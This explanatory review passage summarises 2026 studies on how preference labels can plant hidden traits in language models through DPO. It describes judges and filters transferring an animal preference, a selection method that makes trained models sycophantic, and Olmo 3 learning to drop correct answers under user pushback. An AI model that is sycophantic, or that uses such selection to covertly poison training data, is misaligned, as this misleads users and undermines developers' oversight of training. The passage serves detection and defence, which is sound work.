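In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had an ordinary Qwen 2.5 7B write five number sequences for each prompt. A second copy served as the judge, with a system prompt telling it to love a certain animal. The chosen sequence was the one whose probability the system prompt raised most, and the rejected sequence was the one it raised least. The researchers then used DPO to train one model on these pairs and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped. The model trained on the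 judge's labels gave the target animal a higher probability than the other model did on 82% of questions for cats and 96% for lions, but only 52% for pandas.

When the same judge read two sequences and named the one it preferred, as judges normally do, the figures were 0%, 12% and 34%. The preference went the wrong way, so this setup gave no sign of successful transfer. A judge trained to love the animal did better for lions and pandas but not for cats. For now, the risk from labels alone seems greater when the filter uses a model's probabilities than when it uses a judge's written verdict.

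*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) found something similar when a judge's scores served as the reward. The judge's favorite animal affected the trained model in 17 of 48 setups. The changes were small, often a few percent in the relative probability of two animal names, and the researchers detected no transfer with judges from another model family. This is another reason to choose a judge unrelated to the trained model, although it doesn't prove that such a judge is safe.

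A filter can even create a hidden trait in pairs that someone else wrote. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026) introduces logit-linear selection, which scores a pair by how much a system prompt raises a model's preference for the chosen response. The score has the same form as the one Liu and colleagues used to find bad labels, with the system prompt as the positive prompt and no prompt as the negative one. Hu and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter model to select 25,000 of 740,000 existing pairs with a system prompt about being extremely sycophantic. DPO on the selected pairs made five models more sycophantic, including four unrelated to the selecting model. Using a filter from a different model family did not prevent this, so a developer who filters by probabilities should check what the filter's prompt could encourage.

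### A hidden effect in a real dataset

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked the 7B version of Olmo 3 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then told it that it was wrong. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time after, although nobody had tried to build a trait into the preference pairs.

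Almost none of the training pairs showed a user correcting the model, and the chosen responses were no more agreeable than the rejected ones. When exactly one response endorsed a user's false belief, that response was chosen only 10.6% of the time. A judge checking for sycophancy would have approved most of these labels.

The main cause was the delta learning half of the data, which labels Qwen3-32B's responses as chosen and Qwen3-0.6B's as rejected. The larger model gave in to pressure 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on those pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and reversing the labels reduced it to 0.6%. Training on the other half, in which GPT-4.1 chose between responses from many models, produced less than half the increase seen with the full dataset.

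Blank and colleagues then trained 15 models on responses from different pairs of generators. The ratio of the two generators' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in the trained models. Larger generators tend to give in more often, so the ratio may partly reflect differences in size. Still, the reversed labels show that what the trained model learned depended on which generator wrote the chosen responses.

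Filtering out the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible had little effect, and a random sample of 75,000 pairs was enough to produce the full increase. The signal was spread thinly over the whole dataset, so there was no small group of bad pairs to remove.

The more practical remedy is to test the generators before they write any pairs. A developer can ask each one a few hundred factual questions, push back on the correct answers and compare how often they give in. If the generator meant to write the chosen responses gives in much more often, the developer can replace it, use one model for both chosen and rejected responses, or have a judge choose among responses from many models. Running the same test on the model being trained, before and after DPO, will show whether it still learned to give in more often.

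Hu and colleagues offer a way to look for traits nobody thought to test for. They keep the model's weights fixed, search for a system prompt that would make it prefer the chosen responses, and then have the model put that prompt into words. On pairs selected for sycophancy, one result included "I will only compliment you." On randomly selected pairs, the prompts were almost always generic. So far, the only preference data they have tried this on is data where they had planted the trait themselves.
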